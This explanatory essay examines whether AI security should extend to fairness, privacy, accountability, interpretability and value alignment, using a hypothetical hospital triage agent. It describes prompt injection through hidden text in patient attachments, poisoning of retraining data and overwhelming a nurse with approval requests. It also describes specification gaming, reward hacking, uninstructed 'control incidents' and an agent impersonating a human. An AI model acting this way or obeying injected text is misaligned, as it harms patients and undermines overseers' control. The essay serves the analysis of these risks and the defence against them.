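# Extending security to fairness, privacy, accountability, interpretability and value alignment in autonomous intelligent systems

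## What does security mean, and what changes when a system learns and acts?

Computer security is the branch of engineering that keeps computer systems and the information in them dependable when someone is trying to make them fail. It developed around banks and armies, and for most of its history its practitioners protected data and machines, such as account balances, secret files and the servers that hold them. Researchers and government agencies now apply its methods to autonomous intelligent systems, which learn from data and choose actions with little or no human direction at each step. Many of them also discuss five further properties (fairness, privacy, accountability, interpretability and value alignment) alongside these older concerns, but they disagree about whether "security" is the right word for them all.

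### The classical vocabulary

An asset is anything worth protecting, such as a patient's record, a trained model or a clinic's ability to stay open. An attacker, or adversary, is a person or organisation that wants to steal, alter or disable the asset, and may well be an insider. A vulnerability is a weakness in design, code or working practice that the attacker can use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes AI security as an interaction between these elements.

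Engineers write down their assumptions about attackers in a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what that party knows and can do. A security policy states briefly what the system must allow and forbid. A hospital's policy might allow nurses to open the record of any patient their department has treated in the past ninety days. The policy has to come before the mechanisms, because engineers can't judge whether a lock is good without a rule about who should get in.

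Most such rules serve confidentiality, integrity or availability, the classical security properties. The U.S. Code defines all three in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and it fails when a clerk sells a politician's medical file. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and it fails when someone changes a recorded penicillin allergy to "none". The statute's definition of confidentiality already includes protecting personal privacy, and its definition of integrity includes non-repudiation, the assurance that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message.

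Availability means timely and reliable access. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected machines in several British hospitals. The hospitals shut down their networks to contain it, then had to close their emergency departments because doctors received X-ray images through a distant server. Patients lost care even where nobody had read or altered a record.

### Accident and malice

Safety engineers also try to prevent harm, and Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networks to distinguish safety from security. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob receives a possibly damaged message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with *S*. If noise has flipped a few bits, the numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob can ask Alice to resend the message.

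If Eve can alter the message in transit, she can change "5 mg" to "50 mg", apply the same public formula to her version and replace *S* with the new value. Bob's comparison will still succeed, so the checksum gives no protection against her even though it works as designed.

A message authentication code closes this gap with a secret key *k* that Alice and Bob share. Alice sends *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*). Eve may know the algorithm, but without *k* she has no practical way to find the value that matches her altered message. Lin and colleagues generalise from this example to a definition based on intent, in which safety covers accidents and security covers deliberate attacks. The example also shows why security is hard to test. An engineer can measure how often noise corrupts a message and calculate how many errors a checksum will miss, but Eve's alterations have no natural frequency to measure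 because she looks for the case that the tests left out.

### A hospital agent

A hospital might install an agent to handle the messages patients send through its web portal. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, describes portals where staff cannot read every message in time, so models must sort and route them. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,569 patient messages for this purpose. In its method, a language model judges which message in each pair is more urgent, and the inbox is ordered by the share of comparisons in which each message was judged more urgent. An inbox of *n* messages needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 435 for an inbox of 30. Two small models trained for the task scored 15 and 16 points higher on the paper's measures of inbox sorting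 than a model of the same size without that training.

The invented agent ranks messages in this way and then acts on the ranking. Its inputs are the messages, any files patients attach, and the parts of the health record relevant to urgency, such as diagnoses and current medication. Its tools are software functions for searching the record, writing to the appointment calendar, sending replies and alerting a nurse. Its memory holds notes from earlier conversations, such as that a patient can only come on Tuesdays. The agent plans a step, chooses a tool, runs it, updates the stored state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives this loop as the standard design for such agents. In a slower outer loop, the hospital retrains the model each month on which messages clinicians moved up or down, which patients attended, and which ended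 up in the emergency department.

The agent affects both the patients who write to it and those whose messages are lower in the queue. Doctors tend to deal with messages in the order they appear, as Gatto and colleagues point out, so a patient's place in the queue affects their share of a doctor's attention. Nurses, booking staff and relatives who write on a patient's behalf also depend on the agent.

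A conventionally trained security engineer might begin with a policy that only staff treating a patient may read the record, only the agent and the booking office may change the calendar, and every message reaches a clinician within two working days. The threat model could then look like this.

| Asset | Attacker | What the attacker knows and can do | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Outsider with a stolen staff password | Knows the login page; can open whatever that member of staff can open | Confidentiality |
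| Appointment calendar | Dishonest employee | Knows the booking software; can move a friend ahead of other patients | Integrity |
| Message service | Extortionist | Knows only the public address; can flood the agent with long messages | Availability |
| The agent's software | Criminal inside a supplier's network | Knows the update process; can slip in a component before installation | Integrity |

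The flood is a realistic threat. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a security framework that uses a healthcare system as its worked example, lists flooding and endless loops of calls between agents and tools among the ways to cut clinicians off from health records. Each row has a familiar remedy: a second login factor, a second signature on changes to the calendar, a limit on message volume, or a digital signature on updates. A hospital that skipped this work would be negligent. But the threat model assumes four things about how software behaves, and the agent violates all of them.

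### What the classical threat model takes for granted

In a conventional triage program, a programmer has written down what counts as urgent, and a reviewer can compare that rule with the policy. A reviewer who inspects the agent finds a training procedure and several billion numbers, but no such rule. A learning system gets its behaviour directly from data, as McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. The hospital could not easily write the rule itself, either. Gatto and colleagues know of no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine, and they note that clinicians' judgements of urgency vary with specialty, experience and location. For most of their messages, they therefore inferred urgency from a clinician's reply. A reply that sent the patient to the emergency department put the message at Level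 1 of six, while advice on self-care put it at Level 5.

Examples of this kind can influence a system more than written instructions do. In a case study in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a small classifier trained on artificial portal messages scored 0.81 on urgency (averaged over the urgency classes, with a maximum of 1), against 0.295 for a general model given only a prompt. The models were of different types and the test messages were also artificial, so the size of the gap may differ in a real clinic. Still, anyone who can influence the examples can influence how the system ranks messages. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data or stored memory so that the system learns what the attacker wants. An authentication code on the finished model file would show that nobody had changed the file since training, but not what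 data went into it.

Conventional software can also enforce the separation of data from instructions. In SQL injection, an attack that dates from the 1990s, someone types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing inherent in the process marks any of that text as data only. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

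Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. A patient could attach a document to a message and hide instructions in the document, in white text on a white background, to rank the message first or fetch somebody else's record. The message would come from a genuine account over an encrypted connection, with a valid authentication code. Every mechanism that protected Bob from Eve would work, but the attack could still succeed because the authentic sender wrote the malicious instructions. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) similarly concludes that secure communication is not enough for self-driving vehicles that exchange data once a participant sets out to deceive the others. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, although designers can reduce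 its likelihood and the damage it does. *MPIB* (2026) measures how often prompt injection would lead to serious patient harm, using 9,697 clinical test cases that cover instructions in the user's own prompt and in documents the model retrieves.

Test results can also go out of date. If the hospital tests a conventional program in March, it can expect the same program in June unless somebody installs a new version. The agent, however, is an adaptive system, meaning that its behaviour changes after release through new training, memory, new tools or feedback. McGraw and colleagues warn that an attacker can gradually retrain a system that is still learning by choosing what to send it, and they consider the attack subtle and reasonably easy. Drift can also happen without an attacker. They also list feedback loops, in which a model's output returns as its input. Suppose the agent wrongly ranks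 a certain kind of message low. Clinicians reach those messages late, when many of the complaints have passed, and reply with advice on self-care. The next month's training data then record the messages as not urgent, which reinforces the error. Risk assessments go out of date in the same way. Hamad and Steinhorst observe that engineers mostly carry them out at the design stage, with the information they have at the time.

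Finally, an older triage program would have printed a score and left a nurse to decide what to do. The agent acts on its own outputs by making or cancelling bookings and sending messages that patients will follow. Dehghantanha would treat the language model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before it is executed. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on agent security, it explained that the distinctive risks of agents arise where developers combine a model's outputs with the functions of other software. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2026) includes the case of an uncompromised model whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The hospital's threat model has no row for this case because there is no attacker to enter in the second column. In October 2026, NIST and two other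 US agencies named such events "control incidents". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these are incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. They differ from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, because the AI system is the source of the trouble.

### Five further properties

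MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) reports from a NIST workshop that even a technically secure system can do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. The hospital agent, for example, could follow its policy fully and still harm the people around it.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups, under a stated definition. The definition matters because requiring equal waiting times is different from requiring that real emergencies have an equal chance of reaching the top of the queue. The agent would fail both requirements if it consistently ranked patients who write in halting English below fluent writers with the same symptoms.

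Privacy means limiting what others can learn about people and where information about them goes. It overlaps with confidentiality, but a system can keep intruders out and still send information to the wrong place. This happens when the agent texts a reminder naming the sexual health clinic to a phone number that a sixteen-year-old shares with a parent.

Accountability is the ability to establish who or what caused an outcome, and to make someone answer for it. Suppose the agent works under the booking office's shared login and an urgent appointment disappears. The log records only the login and the time, so the hospital cannot tell whether the agent or a receptionist deleted the entry, or on whose instruction. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that shared credentials are a known weakness of current agents, and describes NIST's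 proposal to give each agent a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system behaves as it does. Suppose a nurse finds that a system has ranked a message about jaw pain and sweating, possible signs of a heart attack, 24th out of 30. She can see which comparisons the message lost, but not which words or which entry in the record caused the losses. The engineers cannot tell her whether the next such message will rank higher.

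Value alignment means that a system pursues what the people it serves or affects intend and value. Suppose the hospital retrains the agent to shorten the time between a patient's message and the appointment. The agent learns to offer everyone the next free telephone slot, including patients who need a physical examination. The average wait falls, but a patient with a lump that a doctor should have felt gets a ten-minute call. Engineers call this specification gaming, since the system meets the objective as written but misses its purpose.

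## Why has security widened to cover these five properties?

In 2015, researchers already worried about many of the ways the hospital agent could fail, but did not treat them all as security problems. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the computer science of dependable AI into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that a system meeting those requirements has no unwanted effects. Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties. Control means ensuring that people can correct a system once it is running. The paper discussed value alignment under validity and put privacy in a separate part of the agenda on law and ethics.

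They did expect security to grow. For very capable systems whose validity and control problems remained unsolved, they suggested research on "containers" that would limit what a system could affect. Security researchers would then have to defend against attacks from within a system as well as from outside.

### From 2015 to 2025

The same year, *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (Atkinson, 2015) argued that autonomous machines break down in ways that other software does not, and that each kind of breakdown gives attackers a new way to attack. An autonomous system must decide what to do next with limited time, information and computing power. No planning program can be guaranteed to find every conflict between its goals in a reasonable time, so designers rely on rules of thumb about where to look. An attacker who can create the conditions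 in which a rule of thumb fails can make the machine misbehave without breaking into it.

One of Atkinson's examples is a conflict between an explicit goal and a default policy. The hospital might tell its agent to fill every cancelled appointment within an hour, while staff assume that frail patients need a day's notice to arrange transport. The conflict might never appear on a quiet day, but someone could provoke it at will by repeatedly booking and cancelling appointments. Atkinson found similar weaknesses in how machines reason, plan, form beliefs and learn. His paper contains no experiments, and he presented its central claim, about where these faults come from, as a conjecture. But he recognised that the same fault can arise by accident or be caused deliberately, a difficulty that later writers kept meeting.

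By 2020 the list of properties had grown. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, started from "trustworthy computing", a research programme that followed a 1999 report from the US National Academies. That programme covered reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. Wing added others for AI, including accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and the ethical use of data. Security was still one property among many, as it had been in 2015.

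Wing also proposed that engineers should try to prove that a model has the new properties, as they already do for some conventional software. In formal verification, *M* ⊨ *P* means that a system *M* satisfies a property *P*. A learned model needs a further term, because its behaviour depends on data:

*D*, *M* ⊨ *P*

For the hospital, *M* could be the ranking model and *P* the requirement that two messages describing the same symptoms get the same rank, however fluent the writing. *D* would describe the messages the portal is likely to receive. A proof would hold only for messages that fit *D*, so the hospital could not rely on it after opening a clinic for a different group of patients. Wing acknowledged that some properties, such as transparency, may never have a formal definition. This limits how far they can be secured in practice, because engineers need to state a policy before they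 can enforce it.

By 2025 some authors had widened the definition of security itself. Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Security Map* that AI security now covers individuals and society as well as the AI. The networking company Cisco used a narrower definition. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) defined AI security as "ensuring AI accountability" and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity throughout their life. They emphasised accountability because companies are giving agents the permissions and resources of human staff, and people need to be able to audit and control what the agents do with them. Their separate definition of AI safety covers ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values. Of the five properties, Cisco therefore included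 only accountability in security and placed fairness and value alignment under safety. Neither definition mentions privacy by name.

These texts contain the beginnings of three different arguments for widening security, and each argument supports a different selection of the five properties.

### Attacks on the property itself

Someone may want the hospital agent to be unfair. A dismissed employee might want to discredit the hospital, or an extortionist might threaten to expose a bias that he introduced himself. Suppose that 1,000 urgent messages arrive each month, 50 of them from patients who write in halting English. At first the agent puts 90% of urgent messages from both groups in the top third of the queue. The attacker then poisons the retraining data so that the rate for the 50 falls to 40%. The overall rate becomes

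(950 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 87.5%.

A fall of 2.5 points could pass for ordinary monthly variation, so the hospital will probably miss the attack if it monitors only the overall rate. Reporting each group separately will show a fall of 50 points for one of them. The hospital has to measure fairness to notice that someone has tampered with its data.

This argument applies to all five properties. An attacker can try to learn whether a colleague has been a patient through membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data. A dishonest clerk can make the agent appear responsible for a booking that he deleted. An attacker can also manipulate the explanations a model gives, and a company that runs a private clinic could try to redirect the agent to fill the clinic's appointments. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks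 in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists misaligned goals among the security risks of agents because an agent with tools and a memory can act on a bad goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot can only write about it.

A conservative security engineer could reply that these are old attacks with new consequences. Poisoning the training data violates integrity, and membership inference violates confidentiality. Kato and colleagues' map gives this reply some support. Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, it lists six elements an AI system should have, including explainability and fairness of output, and a loss of integrity can damage all six. On this view, the hospital needs better protection for its training data, and fairness is only one of the things that will suffer if that protection fails. I think this view is right about the cause of the attack,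 but it does not help the hospital detect an attack.

The argument is weakest for interpretability, because an attacker seldom gains from confusing the staff except to hide another attack. It also does not cover unintentional bias.

### Harm without a breach

The hospital agent can injure patients while every record stays confidential, every file stays intact and the service never goes down. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described the general problem. A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the agent can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. In an example they borrowed, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet this requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and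 cleaning up the same dirt again.

Both problems can occur in the hospital without any attack. If the designers assumed that patients write fluently, φ is false for some patients, and the agent may misjudge how ill they are. If the designers required only a short average wait, ψ is wrong, and the agent can satisfy it with telephone calls to people who need an examination.

Researchers can test for the fairness problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models' triage recommendations with those of physicians, changes a patient's gender where it should make no difference to the decision. It also changes the tone of messages but not their clinical content. The changes in tone matter because earlier studies associated them with underrepresented patients and poorer care. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applies similar changes to patient texts, such as swapping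 or removing gender or making the patient sound less certain. It covers 800 clinical texts and three yes-or-no questions about treatment, with 28,800 readings by models and 7,200 by people. The hospital could test its agent the same way, by altering one detail in a message and checking whether the message moves in the queue. A network scan or a check of file signatures would not reveal such a difference.

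This argument supports fairness and value alignment most strongly. It also covers privacy, as with the clinic reminder sent to a shared phone, and accountability, as with the log that records only a shared login. The case for interpretability is less direct. A ranking that nobody can explain does no harm if it is correct, but if it is wrong, staff will struggle to find and correct the cause. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) accepts the argument for fairness at least, and proposes that the definition of a breach include discriminatory outcomes.

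The argument also applies to mistakes that are not usually considered security failures. A nurse who follows an out-of-date dosing chart can harm a patient while all three classical properties hold, and most hospitals would call that a medical error. The argument shows that the classical properties are not enough to keep patients safe, but it does not show that whatever is missing belongs to security. This is the main objection of those who want a narrow definition.

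Some cryptographers widen security by broadening the old properties instead of adding new ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) holds that confidentiality, integrity and availability are still the most meaningful way to describe both the safety and the security of an AI system. Its version of integrity covers incorrect and unreliable responses as well as tampering, so the agent would lose integrity whenever it ranked a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, even if nobody had interfered with it. This is much broader than the definition in the U.S. Code, which concerns improper modification and destruction.

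The table gives an attack and an accident for each property in the hospital.

| Property | Asset | An attacker's aim | A failure that needs no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Each patient's chance of timely care | Push one group's messages down the queue | The training examples come mostly from fluent writers, so the agent misreads others |
| Privacy | Patients' control over who learns what about them | Find out whether a colleague's record was in the training data | The agent sends a clinic reminder to a phone that the patient shares |
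| Accountability | A record that ties each action to whoever caused it | Make a deleted booking look like the agent's work | The agent and the receptionists use the same login |
| Interpretability | Staff's ability to see why a message has its rank | Produce an innocent explanation for a manipulated ranking | Engineers cannot trace a low rank to anything in the message |
| Value alignment | The match between the agent's objective and patients' needs | Redirect the agent into filling a private clinic's appointments | The agent shortens waits by offering calls to people who need an examination |

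### Safeguards as targets

Suppose the hospital acts on the table by logging everything the agent does, asking a nurse to approve unusual bookings, showing the reasons for each ranking and retraining the agent on clinicians' corrections. Each of these safeguards gives an attacker a new target.

The log is an obvious target for anyone who wants to hide what they have done. It is also a new collection of sensitive data. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. An attacker can also target the nurse, by sending so many requests for approval that she stops reading them or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each look too small to question.

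Explanations can help people exploit an AI system. If patients can see that the phrase "crushing chest pain" moved a message to the top, some of them will start to use it. Kato and colleagues list explainability among the AI features that people can abuse to carry out cyberattacks, and recommend explanation methods that conceal information about the model.

Value training has a similar weakness, because the hospital's agent learns what clinicians want from the messages they move up or down. A staff member who moves the same kind of message down every day teaches the agent to do the same. Some agents also review their past failures and revise their strategies. Su and colleagues warn that this reflection can lead to reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming, and to errors that reinforce themselves through the agent's memory.

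Accountability, interpretability and value alignment depend on mechanisms of this sort, so the argument applies best to them. It applies to fairness and privacy through the data that support them. To compare waiting times between groups, for instance, the hospital may have to record patients' ethnicity or first language, and it then has to protect those records.

Security engineers, however, have protected audit logs for decades without a new definition of security. A log needs integrity, and a list of patients' ethnicities needs confidentiality. Much of the argument therefore adds new assets to the threat model but leaves its properties unchanged. Human oversight is the exception, because a perfectly working approval system and a complete log won't help if the nurse has 400 requests to handle in one shift. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the state of systems and information,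 so they don't cover whether a person has the time and authority to intervene.

### The 2026 taxonomy of agent security

The most detailed recent attempt to extend the classical list comes from Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, who reviewed 66 studies of security threats to agents built on language models. They describe each threat with four sets of labels:

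*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

*S* is the part of the system that the threat affects, such as its memory or its tools. *B* is the boundary where the attacker's information or authority enters or spreads, such as the one between the agent and its environment. *P* is the security property that the attack violates, and *A* is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the attack.

In the example of the patient who hides instructions in an attached document to obtain someone else's record, *S* would include the agent's reasoning and tools, and *B* would be the boundary with the environment, where the agent reads the document. *P* would include confidentiality, because the patient receives another person's data. *A* would be a single agent. A threat can have several labels of each type, and the labels do not show the order of events. The taxonomy classifies 32 families of threats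 this way.

For *P*, Baek and colleagues keep confidentiality, integrity and availability and add six properties:

- **Goal integrity** means that the agent pursues its authorised objective, within its constraints, and no attacker redirects it. An agent that fills a private clinic's appointments may plan every step sensibly and still lack goal integrity.
- **State and knowledge integrity** protects the agent's observations, memory and retrieved information from unauthorised changes. A false note that a patient prefers telephone appointments could affect that patient's care for years.
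- **Action and authorisation integrity** means that the agent stays within the authority people have given it, even when it combines several tools. The hospital may allow the agent to search records and to send messages, but it has not thereby allowed the agent to send records to strangers.
- **Interaction and trust integrity** means that the agent treats information according to where it came from. A patient's attachment can tell the agent about symptoms, but it has no authority to give the agent orders.
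- **Oversight and accountability** means that people can observe important actions and attribute them to someone, and that supervisors have the information and authority to stop unsafe behaviour. It covers the overworked nurse, whom the classical properties leave out.
- **Physical safety** applies to agents that act on the physical world, and means that their actions do not cause injury or damage. It would matter if the hospital connected its agent to a robot that delivers medicines. A delivery could be fully authorised and still knock somebody over.

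Accountability is the only one of the five properties that appears in this list by name. Goal integrity covers part of value alignment. The taxonomy includes agents that game their objectives or hide their intentions, but it counts deceptive misalignment only when an attacker induced it, someone planted it, or it can be exploited as a security failure. Privacy has no entry of its own. When one agent extracts personal data from another in an experiment, Baek and colleagues record a loss of confidentiality. Fairness and interpretability are missing. The requirement that supervisors can observe an agent's actions comes close to interpretability, but a supervisor can see what an agent did without understanding why.

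The taxonomy has these omissions because it covers properties that an attacker can violate and safeguards that an attacker can defeat, but mostly leaves out harm that occurs without a breach. If the hospital used it as a checklist, its engineers would look for hijacked goals and poisoned memories, but they would have no reason to check whether the agent ranks women's messages lower than men's.

The evidence behind the new properties is also uneven. Baek and colleagues examined in detail 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. These focus on prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety restrictions), poisoned memory and attacks through tools, and less on human oversight. Sixteen tested single agents, and only seven tested a defence. Studies without public materials were excluded, so the sample may not represent the whole field, but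 within it the case for goal integrity has much more experimental support than the case for oversight.

The studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In the hospital, a hidden instruction might change only the model's text, or it might also change the agent's plan or even the calendar. Baek and colleagues want researchers to report these outcomes separately, because researchers can't tell from the model's text alone whether any patient lost an appointment.

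Many researchers still use the older definition. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, defines security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information. It assesses fairness, value alignment, interpretability and accountability under separate headings, much as Wing did in 2020.

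## Should fairness and human values count as security at all?

Lin and colleagues would count fairness and human values as security only where someone intends the harm. They define AI security as a system's ability to maintain its confidentiality, integrity and availability under intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They put bias, interpretability and alignment with human values under safety, and the protection of patients' data under security.

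On these definitions, the hospital agent has a safety problem if it ranks patients who speak halting English too low because it saw few examples of such speech. It has a security problem if a dismissed employee poisoned the training data, even if the same patients wait just as long. Lin and colleagues separate the two cases because the remedies differ. More varied training examples would fix the safety problem, but the employee could poison those as well, so the hospital would also have to control who can write to the training data. Lin and colleagues also want funders and regulators to know whether they are dealing with a safety risk or a security risk.

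In practice, the hospital will seldom know the cause when it discovers the failure. A monthly report would show the same drop for one group of patients in both cases, and somebody would have to investigate to find out whether it was a security matter. Lin and colleagues accept that the two fields overlap and recommend that organisations manage them together, with testers who look for accidental failures as well as attacks.

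### Three alternatives to a test of intent

Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), approach the question from ethics, citing an earlier review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The review found eleven recurring values, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Security was not among them, and came up only in the discussion of privacy and avoiding harm. Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that security is necessary but not sufficient for several ethical principles, perhaps for all of them. Fairness needs security because poisoned training data can make a system unfair, but security is not enough because ordinary data can also make it unfair.

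Calling security "necessary" for fairness is a little strong, since an agent with weak passwords could treat patients fairly for years if no one attacked it. But the hospital can't rely on that fairness continuing unless the agent is secure.

Tuovinen and Halunen also point out that ethics guidelines treat security as something an organisation owes to the people its system affects, whereas organisations tend to think first of their own assets. The hospital would lose money if its ranking model were stolen, but a skewed model would move some patients down the queue.

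NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk management framework, treats security and fairness as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It lists seven characteristics: security and resilience, safety, fairness, privacy, validity and reliability, accountability and transparency, and explainability and interpretability. NIST ties security to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and calls "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable. It warns that organisations will often have to trade one characteristic against another, and that measurement can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it. On this approach, fairness matters as much as security but doesn't have to count as part of it.

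| Property | Lin and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Safety, unless an attacker causes the bias | A separate characteristic |
| Privacy | Security, where it concerns patients' data | A separate characteristic |
| Accountability | An organisational safeguard that safety and security share | A characteristic that relates to all the others |
| Interpretability | Safety, though it can help staff detect attacks | A separate characteristic |
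| Value alignment | Safety | Not listed; validity, meaning fitness for the intended use, comes closest |

Other writers use security as the broad term. Kato and colleagues extend AI security to individuals and society, and Jenkins and colleagues would count a discriminatory outcome as a breach. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and Lakera, gives a similarly broad meaning to safety instead. It defines safety as the prevention of every unacceptable outcome, accidental or adversarial, and treats security as a part of it. Under this scheme, an agent that rejects CVs from a protected minority has a safety problem, and an agent without traceable logs has a security problem.

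They want an umbrella term because failures in agents spread from one component to another. In one of their examples, an agent negotiating with suppliers pursues its goal too aggressively and impersonates a human without permission, so a misaligned goal causes an authorisation failure. They say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably from then on. Yet they still found the distinction useful for organising their tests. They divide their published data, 10,796 records of agent runs, into a security part and a safety part, with separate experiments for each.

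### Counting the attacks

Part of this dispute depends on how often attackers exploit AI systems. If they rarely do, most unfair or misaligned behaviour has no attacker behind it, and a definition of security based on an attacker's intent leaves most of the harm to other fields.

In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases for cases. Four collect reports about AI: the AIAAIC repository (some 1,400 entries), the AI Incident Database (about 650), the AI Vulnerability Database (fewer than 50), and a map called Where in the World is AI? The other two, a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, cover cybersecurity in general.

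Tuovinen and Halunen set four criteria: a real event was reliably reported (incident), someone deliberately exploited a weakness (intrusion), demonstrable harm followed (impact), and the weakness lay in an AI component rather than the ordinary software around it (intelligence). They narrowed the larger databases with search terms such as "attack", "hack" and "poison", then read the remaining entries by hand.

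Six incidents met all four criteria. Trolls provoked the Twitter bot Tay into posting hate speech, and others used prompt injection to hijack a second Twitter bot, remoteli.io. Facebook users slightly altered posts to get COVID-19 disinformation past an automatic filter. A coordinated group got a suicide video past TikTok's moderation by uploading many versions of it. Criminals defeated facial recognition in a Chinese local tax system and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. An attacker replaced a dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with malicious code. This last case fits the criteria poorly because swapping a software package is a conventional supply-chain attack.

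Another 27 incidents met three criteria fully and the fourth in part. Most were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more might have qualified, but the databases contained too little detail to tell, sometimes because the linked article was behind a paywall.

Tuovinen and Halunen offer four possible reasons for the low numbers. Attackers may seldom exploit AI weaknesses, victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, reports may be in places the databases don't cover, or the keywords may have missed relevant entries. They assume all four played a part. They found no relevant cases in either of the general cybersecurity databases, and suspect that security specialists may not recognise some AI weaknesses as vulnerabilities.

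These figures are nearly three years old, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are in 2026. They also don't measure how much unfairness AI systems cause, because the intrusion criterion excluded every failure without an intruder. They do show that there was little documented evidence of attacks on fairness in 2023, since none of the six incidents involved an attacker who skewed a system's decisions about who should get a job, a loan or an appointment.

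### The renamed institutes

In 2025, two governments changed the scope of their AI institutes. Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, announced in February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. He said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a letter to a select committee on the same date, he wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (UK Parliament, 2025).

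People disagreed about whether this was a change. Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the institute had always had, and a spokesperson for his department, quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), said that bias had never been one of them. But eWeek noted that when the institute launched in 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", with social harms listed first. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, said he feared the government would leave unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute.

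The UK's new boundary differs from the one Lin and colleagues draw. Kyle still allowed that danger might come "from the models themselves", with no malicious person involved, so the institute still covers the most serious failures of value alignment, which Lin and colleagues would classify as safety. Kyle seems to have selected risks based on their severity and their bearing on national security and crime, more than on whether anyone intended them.

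The United States also renamed its institute and narrowed its work in a similar way. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and its listed tasks did not include bias. By 2026, MeriTalk was calling NIST's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

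Fairness may not stay on NIST's list either. According to a notice now at the top of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is still revising the framework. The instruction does not mention fairness, but the 2023 text explains fairness partly in terms of equity.

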